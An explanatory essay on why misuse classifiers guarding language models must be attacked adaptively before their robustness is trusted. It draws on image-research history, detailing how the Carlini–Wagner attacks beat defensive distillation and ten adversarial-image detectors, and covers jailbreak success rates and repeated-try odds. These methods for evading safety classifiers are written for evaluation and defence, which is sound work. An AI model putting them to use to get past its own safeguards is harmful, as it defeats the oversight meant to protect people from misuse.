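# Why Misuse Classifiers Must Be Attacked Before Their Robustness Is Trusted

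## What a misuse classifier does, and why test accuracy does not measure robustness

A misuse classifier is a model that labels prompts or answers as dangerous or acceptable, so that a system can block the dangerous ones. Developers run it alongside a language model, an AI that answers questions and writes text or code, to detect requests for help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. The language model is usually trained to refuse these requests itself, but that training fails often enough that developers want a separate check. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many or all of the dangerous requests in a domain, while a narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or circumstances.

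A classifier's robustness is how well it performs against people who are trying to get past it. Published figures often measure accuracy on a static test instead, which is a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. The difference showed up early in image recognition, where Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defences in 2016 and 2017 that had done well in their developers' own tests. The usual remedy is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its failures before real attackers do.

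### Where the classifier sits and what it scores

An input classifier reads the prompt before the language model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, usually while the model is still producing it, so that the system can cut it off partway. Both can miss misuse because they lack context. A strange prompt may look harmless until the model starts to answer it, and an answer may look harmless to a classifier that has no access to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that the AI company Anthropic built to provide that context. It scores the prompt first, then scores the growing answer a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, using the whole conversation.

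The classifier outputs a score that serves as an estimate of how likely the text is to be dangerous. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. The system may send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a blocked biology request to the company's model Claude Fable 5 goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

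Running a large classifier over all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues use two stages. A small classifier scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate one. Since a flag at the first stage only leads to a second check, the developer can set its threshold low without annoying many users. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the first stage was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

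A classifier makes two kinds of errors at any threshold. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a dangerous request that gets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises the false positive rate. A miss rate therefore means little on its own, since a classifier that blocks everything never misses. A low false positive rate can likewise come with many misses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten publicly available classifiers on the same prompts, and the LlamaGuard models among them passed 97–99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. To compare classifiers fairly, testers can hold one error rate fixed and measure the other. Cunningham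 and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 10,000 refusals a day.

Where missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, a developer may accept many more false positives than that. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it wrote that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them, so it set them to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, which it can widen or narrow from model to model. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Unlike moving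 a threshold, retraining can reduce one kind of error without automatically increasing the other.

### Average-case and worst-case error

Once the threshold is fixed, a tester who asks how often dangerous requests get through could mean either of two quantities.

Average-case error is the expected miss rate on a fixed distribution of requests:

average-case error = E[ m(x) ], with x ~ D

Here x is a dangerous request drawn from a distribution D, such as the mix of prompts in a benchmark. The function m(x) is 1 if the classifier lets x through and 0 if it blocks x. E is the expected value, the average of m(x) over requests from D.

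Worst-case error is the miss rate when an attacker may replace each request with the most damaging alternative:

worst-case error = E[ max m(x′) over all x′ in A(x) ], with x ~ D

A(x) is the allowed set, which contains every input the attacker could send in place of x, and x′ is any one of them. The maximum equals 1 if any x′ in the set gets through. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a more general form of the same formula. It uses a loss L(f(x′), y) in place of m, which grows as the model's output f(x′) gets further from the correct label y, and its allowed set is every x′ within a small distance ε of x.

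A classifier can have a very low average-case error and a very high worst-case error. Suppose every dangerous request has 100 possible wordings, all equally common in the benchmark, and the classifier misses exactly one wording of each request. Its average-case error is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100%, because an attacker who finds the missed wording always gets through.

The average case is also easier to measure than the worst case. Carlini and colleagues note that averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs is often enough for the average case. Measuring the worst case requires searching the allowed set, and random sampling is a poor way to search. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails.

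An exact search is infeasible for most practical systems, so testers instead look for bounds on how vulnerable a system is. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain these bounds in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Any successful attack gives a lower bound. An upper bound requires certification, a mathematical proof about every input in the allowed set, and certification methods have not scaled to language models. A tester of a misuse classifier therefore has only the lower bound, which can only rise as attackers improve.

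### Why the allowed set is clear for images and unclear for language

Much of the theory above came from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. For images, the set of allowed changes has a short definition. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the typical rule that an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A change that small leaves a picture of a cat looking like a cat, so if the model's label changes, the model is wrong. Researchers therefore know which changes are allowed and what counts as success before anyone runs an attack. The rule is artificial, since a real attacker need not follow it, but it lets researchers compare defences.

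No such rule fits a misuse classifier. A dangerous answer is bad whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker has no starting text to stay close to. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewording can preserve its meaning. The attacker can use any wording that still gets a useful dangerous answer. Nobody can list all such wordings, or even identify one from the prompt alone, because whether a wording works depends on what the language model replies.

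An answer can also be only partly useful, because a prompt distorted enough to get past a classifier may confuse the model behind it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, using a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond. The model's accuracy was 74.2% with ordinary prompts, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other. The tester has to decide whether an answer of this lower quality counts as a success.

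Such decisions can outweigh everything else in a result. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or target requests on which an attack succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the same experiment in several ways. Attacks that relied on translation succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of 50 final replies the researchers examined from one model, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. The stricter score therefore seems much nearer the truth here, though Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judge against independent human labels.

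Rando and colleagues point out that when a language model is the judge, an attack may fool it as well as the defence. They also note that a defence with a filter similar to the judge will score well for that reason alone. In the extreme case, the defence contains the judge itself, blocks everything the judge would flag, and gets a perfect score.

Rando and colleagues also describe a more hopeful view, that defending against jailbreaks might be simpler than classifying images. A jailbreak defence only has to stop certain content from appearing, whereas an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless. Both points seem right, because the defence's goal is simpler to state even though it is harder to check that a system has met it.

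### What repeated tries do to a 99% score

Take a classifier that catches 99% of the attacks in a benchmark, and an attacker whose every try has the same 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability 0.99^k, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^k

If a classifier catches 99% of harmful prompts and each try is independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting at least one prompt through in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. If it catches 99.9%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries for a 63% chance and 3,000 for 95%. A program that writes and sends prompts automatically can easily make that many tries.

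The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attacks depart from this assumption in both directions. Resending the same prompt to an input classifier with fixed weights gains nothing, because the score is the same. Some requests may also be much better guarded than others. Suppose that the 1% consists of a few topics the classifier never recognises, and that it catches every version of everything else. An attacker interested in a well-guarded topic would then never succeed, however many times they tried. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, a 2026 paper, models this variation by giving each request its own success probability from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Repeated tries at one request then need a different calculation from tries at a new request each time. Averaged over requests,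 the chance that repeated tries at the same request succeed at least once grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

An attacker can also get a new answer by repeating the same prompt, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. For half the requests, at least one reply passed the stricter judge, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. The experiment tested the model's own refusals without a classifier, but an output classifier also has to check varying answers to the same prompt.

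Learning causes the larger departure from independent tries. An attacker who sees which prompts fail can drop those and build on the ones that nearly work. In a toy case, the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal. The attacker's chance of having succeeded at least once then passes 63% on the 14th try and 95% on the 23rd, compared with the 100th and 300th if the chance stays at 1%. Benchmark scores don't measure how fast a real attacker learns. For related reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that testers fix the number of tries in advance and report results for several numbers of tries, since success rises along a different curve for near-duplicate, independent and adaptive attempts.

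### What zero successes in n tries prove

Testers often report that no attack got through. Surgeons have the same kind of evidence when an operation has not yet gone wrong, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a rule for interpreting it. After n cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

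If each try succeeds with probability p, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, since any larger p would make zero successes even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Zero successes in 300 tries are compatible with a true rate of 1%, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%.

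If the true success rate were at that limit, another n tries of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the limit was chosen that way. So even if none of the testers' attacks succeeded, an attacker who makes the same number of tries may still be likely to succeed.

The bound also requires that the tries be independent and come from the same source as the attacks it is supposed to cover. A thousand small variations on one idea provide much less information than a thousand separate ideas. If the prompts came from a public collection, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the collection, not to techniques invented later.

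Young's comparison shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on where the test prompts come from. Qwen3Guard-8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best overall score of the ten classifiers. It was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that Young had newly assembled. Young suspects that public benchmark prompts were in the training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. The new sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but Qwen3Guard's drop is far too large to be due to chance. Another classifier, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points. The new prompts were not adaptive, because each classifier got each prompt once and nobody revised a prompt after seeing it fail.

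### Threat models, access and adaptive attacks

Calling a classifier "robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can see, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one nobody could say what result would prove a claim of robustness false. For a misuse classifier, the threat model might specify an attacker who wants detailed answers to a set of weapons questions, and has an ordinary user account and 100 hours to work with.

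Attackers differ most in their access to the system. White-box attackers see its internals, including its parameters, and can calculate how a change to the input would alter the score. Black-box attackers see only its responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes black-box attackers who receive the model's numerical scores, and can tell when they are getting closer to success, from those who receive only the final text or label. Public users of a hosted model normally have only this last kind of access, although they can learn something even from a refusal with no explanation.

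Security engineers have long advised against relying on a secret design, because designs leak and attackers work them out by probing. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, a defence should work even when attackers know its design. A deployed classifier should therefore not be tested only against outsiders who know nothing about how it works. The principle does allow some secrets, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. The exact boundary of a misuse classifier meets neither condition well. Anthropic took several weeks to revise its biology classifier, and every blocked or answered prompt reveals a little about where the boundary lies.

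Some people defend secrecy on the grounds that several layers of partly hidden safeguards may make failure rare enough in practice. Rando and colleagues, who describe this position, accept that such systems have protected users. But they object that outsiders cannot test these systems rigorously, so nobody can tell a strong defence from one whose weakness has not yet been discovered. A black-box test fairly measures what an outsider can do today, but it does not show what would happen after a leak. Robustness in a white-box test also holds against attackers with less access.

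Whatever the level of access, the attack has to be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs or adjusts it for the particular defence under test. Attacks from earlier papers target earlier defences, so their failure against a new one may show only that they are out of date. Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility", and they ask the inventors of a defence to try as hard as they can to break it once it is finished.

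For images, a program can do most of the work of attacking a classifier. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an algorithm can repeatedly compute and apply the small change that most increases the model's error. Text is made of separate words, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that skilled people still routinely beat automated attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks do better on images. A convincing test of a text classifier is therefore expensive, and its result depends on who the testers were and how long they worked.

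It also removes a useful check on the testers. Schwinn and colleagues explain that in image research, an attack with no limit on pixel changes should always succeed, because it can replace one picture with another. If it fails, the attack or the evaluation is flawed. Attacks on language models can fail even with no limits on the text, unless people put in considerable manual effort. A red team's failure to get past a classifier may therefore mean that the classifier is strong or that the team wasn't good enough.

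## Defensive distillation: a defence that stopped only weak attacks

In 2016, researchers reported that defensive distillation, a defence for image classifiers, had cut the success rate of a known attack from about 95% to 0.5%. Its inventors took that as evidence of robustness. Within a year of their paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, had built an attack that worked on every image they tried. The defence had stopped the earlier attack from finding the classifiers' mistakes but had not removed them.

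### Adversarial examples and their first explanations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f gives the network's label, and ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network mislabel it. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Many altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, which is called transfer.

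When random noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. The search reduced its accuracy to zero with changes about one-sixteenth as large.

Szegedy and colleagues thought that networks had "blind spots", small pockets of possible images that a highly nonlinear function gets wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the networks were instead too linear. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.5 and 784 pixels, the total moves by about 3.9, although no pixel moves by more than 1% of its range.

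This idea led to the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. The gradient measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The method shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of this attack than in random directions, which contradicts the linear explanation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), superposition is sufficient but not necessary for the vulnerability. Without an agreed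 theory, researchers have had to judge defences mainly by attacking them.

### How defensive distillation works

The defence comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes how a network turns scores into probabilities. Just before its final step, an image classifier gives each label i a raw score Zᵢ, called a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

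probability of label i = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 1, but 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7% at T = 100.

The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, then runs it on its training images and records the probabilities. These "soft labels" replace the original labels, so a badly written 7 might now be labelled 60% a 7 and 40% a 1. The developer then trains a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature, and sets its temperature back to 1 before deploying it.

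Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the network from fitting its training images too tightly, so that small changes to an image would affect the output less. Their measurements seemed to confirm this, since distillation shrank the gradients that attackers use by as much as a factor of 10³⁰.

They tested the defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tried to turn 100 images from each collection into each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per network. Their attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes them a lot, and it could alter at most 112 input values. At T = 100, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on the digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the photographs. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage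 points.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, though they expected distillation to help against those too. They wrote that it was unclear how attackers who knew about the defence could adapt to it. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test of the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 digit images. With distillation, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%. This second result added less support than it seemed to, because both attacks depended on the gradients that distillation had shrunk.

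### Why the earlier attacks failed

That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained what had happened to the gradients. During training at T = 100, softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

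When the developer resets the temperature to 1, softmax no longer scales down these huge logits. If the top label's logit leads the runner-up's by 5, as it might in an ordinary network, the runner-up's probability is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of the leader's. If the lead is 500, the ratio is e^(−500), or about 10^(−217), which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient usually rounds to zero as well, so an attack that follows it has no information about which pixels to change.

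Yet dividing all the logits by 100 never changes which one is largest, so an attacker can do the division again and recover the gradients without altering the network's decisions. Carlini and Wagner did this, made two other small changes to the saliency map attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of digit images by changing an average of 36.4 pixels. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison gives no sign that distillation helped, though it doesn't prove that distillation made the network more vulnerable, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

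Vanishing gradients don't explain every failure. One version of the saliency map attack avoids the rounding problem by reading the logits directly, but it still fails because it gives too much weight to labels that have no real chance of being predicted. Larger logits make this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method also failed, even after the division by 100, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

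### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (August 2016), Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks instead of only repairing old ones. They assumed white-box access and began with the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, which was to find the smallest change δ that makes the network give an image x the target label t.

The requirement that the label be t is hard to optimise directly, because a label switches abruptly and gives no sign beforehand that the attack is getting closer. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that measures how far the target is from winning:

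f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here x′ is the altered image, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among all labels except the target. With κ = 0, the loss is the amount by which the target trails its strongest rival, and it reaches zero when the target draws level. The attack then minimises distance and loss together:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

For example, an attacker might want the network to read a picture of a 7 as a 1. The logits are 6 for "7", 4 for "1" and 1 for "9", so f = 6 − 4 = 2. With c = 1, the unaltered picture has a total of 0 + 2 = 2. If a change with a squared length of 0.5 moves the logits to 4.5, 5 and 1, then "1" has the highest logit, f is 0 and the total falls to 0.5, so the attack selects the altered picture. With c = 0.1, the unaltered picture totals only 0.2 and the altered one still totals 0.5, so the attack would leave the picture unchanged.

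The constant c therefore has to be large enough for the attack to change the label. If it is too large, the attack puts too much weight on reaching the target label and changes the input more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that worked by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

The number κ is the confidence margin. With κ = 2, the altered picture in the example has a loss of −0.5, and the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 2. With a larger margin, the network misclassifies the resulting image more decisively, but the image usually has to be changed more.

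The attack gets past distillation because it uses logits. If the logits in the example were 100 times larger, f would start at 200 instead of 2, but it would still respond to small changes in the pixels. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found about a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier researchers had most often recommended for attacks.

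The attack must also produce a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Simply cutting off values outside that range can leave the search stuck, because a pixel far past the limit no longer responds to small adjustments. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel in terms of a new variable w:

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range for any value of w. The attack can therefore search over w without checking the limits.

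### Results against distilled networks

This attack minimises straight-line distance, known as L₂. Carlini and Wagner built two more attacks on the same loss. L₀ minimises the number of changed pixels, and L∞ minimises the largest change to any one pixel. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. The table gives the average change they needed when the target label was random.

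| Distance measure | Digits, ordinary network | Digits, distilled | Photographs, ordinary network | Photographs, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L₂ (straight-line distance) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ (largest change to a pixel) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The size of the changes is more informative than the 100% success rate, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image. On the digits, distillation increased the change needed for a successful attack by about 10–25%. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection. That seems slightly too harsh for the photographs, where the L₂ and L∞ changes grew by about 80%, but even there the average L∞ change was only about 6/255, within the 8/255 limit that image researchers often use.

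Carlini and Wagner also reran the old saliency map attack on networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. Its success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the new L₂ attack, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed to fool a network. Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail more often without making the networks harder to fool.

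They also got past the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples with a large confidence margin (κ) on an ordinary network, then tested them on a distilled one. At κ = 40, all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all transferred at κ = 20, so distillation offered some resistance, but an attacker could overcome it by raising the margin.

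By 2017 the inventors of defensive distillation agreed that attackers could evade it. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that it destroyed the gradients some attacks needed "instead of reducing the model's error". This failure, known as gradient masking, later turned up in many other image defences. Papernot and McDaniel proposed a revised version with an extra label for suspicious images, but called their tests of it preliminary. Carlini and Wagner (2017) also applied their approach to other defences in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using new loss functions to defeat ten methods of detecting adversarial images.

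The original 0.45% was a sound measurement of how often one attack worked, but it was far too low as an estimate of how often any attacker could succeed. Testing more images would have measured that attack's success rate more precisely without correcting the underestimate. Carlini and Wagner advised people who design defences to find out why an attack fails, since the reason may be superficial. They also recommended attacking the defended network directly with a strong method, and checking whether high-confidence examples from an undefended network transfer to it.

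### What images can and cannot teach about text

The same doubt about failed attacks arose for language models. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes attacks that had little success in making chat models produce harmful text, and asks whether the models were robust or the attacks too weak. Researchers can find out by testing an attack on a problem with a known solution. They first try many inputs by brute force until one works, then run the attack over the same set of inputs. If it finds nothing, the attack is too weak. A team testing a misuse classifier could check its own attacks this way.

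The attack itself carries over to text much less well. An attacker with white-box access to a misuse classifier could use its score in place of f, but would have to search over separate words instead of smoothly varying pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that attackers on language models often optimise a substitute goal, such as making the reply begin with agreement, and that the search is so inefficient that it is close to random guessing. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a well-known method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token suffix.

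Defensive distillation was easy to break, but that does not show how easily a text classifier will break. Nasr and colleagues point out that image research was unusual because programs could find strong attacks, whereas in most of computer security people find the best attacks and programs only assist them. Carlini and Wagner published their code, and none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, so anyone with a new image defence could quickly run a strong test.

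## Ten detectors of adversarial images, all evaded

By early 2017 no defence had made image classifiers label adversarial examples reliably, so several research groups tried to detect and reject these images instead. They placed a detector beside the classifier to look for signs of tampering. If the detector flagged an image, the system could refuse it or ask a person to check it. A misuse classifier has the same position beside a language model, so these detectors are its closest precedent in image research. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers to take this approach.

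### What the detectors looked for

Every detector relied on the idea that tampering leaves a trace that ordinary images lack. The seven papers differed on what the trace was.

Three detectors were neural networks trained on normal and adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrained the image classifier with an extra label for adversarial images. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the two kinds apart. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers, much as Anthropic's linear probe reads a language model's activations. This approach works only if attackers' changes are regular enough to learn from examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes one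 such detector that missed changes smaller than those in its training data.

Three more detectors used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in which a collection of images varies, from most variation to least. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that adversarial images had unusually large values in the last components, where ordinary images barely vary. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) trained a classifier on only the first components, so that changes to the others would have no effect. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) applied the analysis to the network's inner layers and passed the results through a chain of simple classifiers.

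Two detectors compared distributions. Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data, since the model would otherwise classify them correctly. Their second detector compared a batch of inputs with ordinary images. It usually needed about 50 adversarial images to raise an alarm, and it could not identify which images in a batch were adversarial. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that adversarial images lie outside the region that natural images occupy. Their detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the network's last hidden layer to measure how close an image was to training images with the same label.

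The last two detectors disturbed the image or the network, on the assumption that an adversarial image's wrong label changes easily. Li and Li blurred the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it. Feinman and colleagues used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, and checked whether the network's output changed from run to run.

The first results looked good. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector separated adversarial digits from ordinary ones perfectly. Metzen and colleagues' detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

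Some of the inventors also considered attackers who knew about the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to make adversarial digits with normal values in the last components and could not produce any. Metzen and colleagues attacked both of their networks at once, which reduced the detector's accuracy almost to chance. They then trained a new detector against such attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. Li and Li had built an earlier detector with over 99% accuracy, but abandoned it when they realised that an informed attacker could remove the traces it used. They designed its replacement so that attackers could not compute a gradient through it.

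### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and the training method but not the trained parameters or the exact training data.

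The zero-knowledge test is the easiest for a detector to pass, so there is little need to run the other tests on a detector that fails it. Carlini and Wagner ran it with their own L₂ attack, which had already beaten defensive distillation. Several of the seven papers had relied on the weaker fast gradient sign method and saliency map attack.

Limited-knowledge attackers train a substitute detector on data similar in size and quality to the defender's. They attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, then try the resulting images on the real detector. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by splitting the training data between attacker and defender. They also let the attacker see the classifier if the detector was separate from it. Their first preprint calls this a black-box attack, but the attacker knows much more than an ordinary user of a hosted model does.

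### One search against two systems

An attacker could make many images that fool the classifier and hope that a few get past the detector. Searching for images that fool both is more efficient. In Carlini and Wagner's slides, the simplest version minimises a sum of three terms:

d(x, x′) + L(x′) + M(x′)

Here d is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label, and M is low when the detector accepts the image. Each step of the search lowers the total, so the attacker accounts for both the classifier and the detector.

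The terms need comparable scales, or one will swamp the others. For detectors that were separate neural networks, Carlini and Wagner therefore merged classifier and detector into one imaginary classifier G with an extra label, "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary label i

G(x) for the extra label = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)ⱼ

Z(x)ᵢ is again the logit for label i, and D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. As long as the highest logit in Z(x) is positive, G picks the extra label exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker can then run the usual attack on G as though it were an ordinary classifier.

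Suppose an attacker is turning a 7 into a 1 and has reached logits of 4 for "7", 6 for "1" and 1 for "9". The classifier already gives the wrong answer, but if D is 0.5, the extra label scores 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is 3 more than "1", so the search continues. If further changes lower D to −0.5 and leave the logits as they were, the extra label scores only 0.5 × 6 = 3. "1" then has the highest score, and the image fools both systems.

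For the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a different term, a penalty that fell to zero once the altered image looked more typical than half of the training images. They first made an image that fooled the classifier, then started a second search from it that included the penalty.

### The dropout detector in all three tests

The dropout detector resisted best. Carlini and Wagner's version runs each image through the network 30 times, with different neurons switched off, and calculates an uncertainty:

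U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

F(x) is the list of probabilities from one run, and ‖F(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. If one run gives probabilities of 1 and 0 for two labels and another gives 0 and 1, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. If both runs give the same probabilities, U is 0. The detector raises an alarm when U exceeds 0.02. Against the two weak attacks, it caught 96% of adversarial digits with a false positive rate below 1%.

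The detector caught 75% of the digit images altered by the zero-knowledge attack and 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

For the perfect-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner first combined the uncertainty with the classifier as before. The attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They looked for the cause instead of reporting that the detector had withstood an adaptive attack. The uncertainty is computed from probabilities instead of logits, and its scale varied too much for the search to balance it against the size of the change to the image.

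They then drew a set of fixed networks, each with different neurons switched off, and searched for an image that gave the target label on all of them. The search left out uncertainty, but such an image gets nearly the same answer on every run, so its uncertainty is low as well. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average L₂ change on the digits rose from 2.05 without a detector to 3.68, which is close to what people would notice. On the photographs, the change grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but remained invisible.

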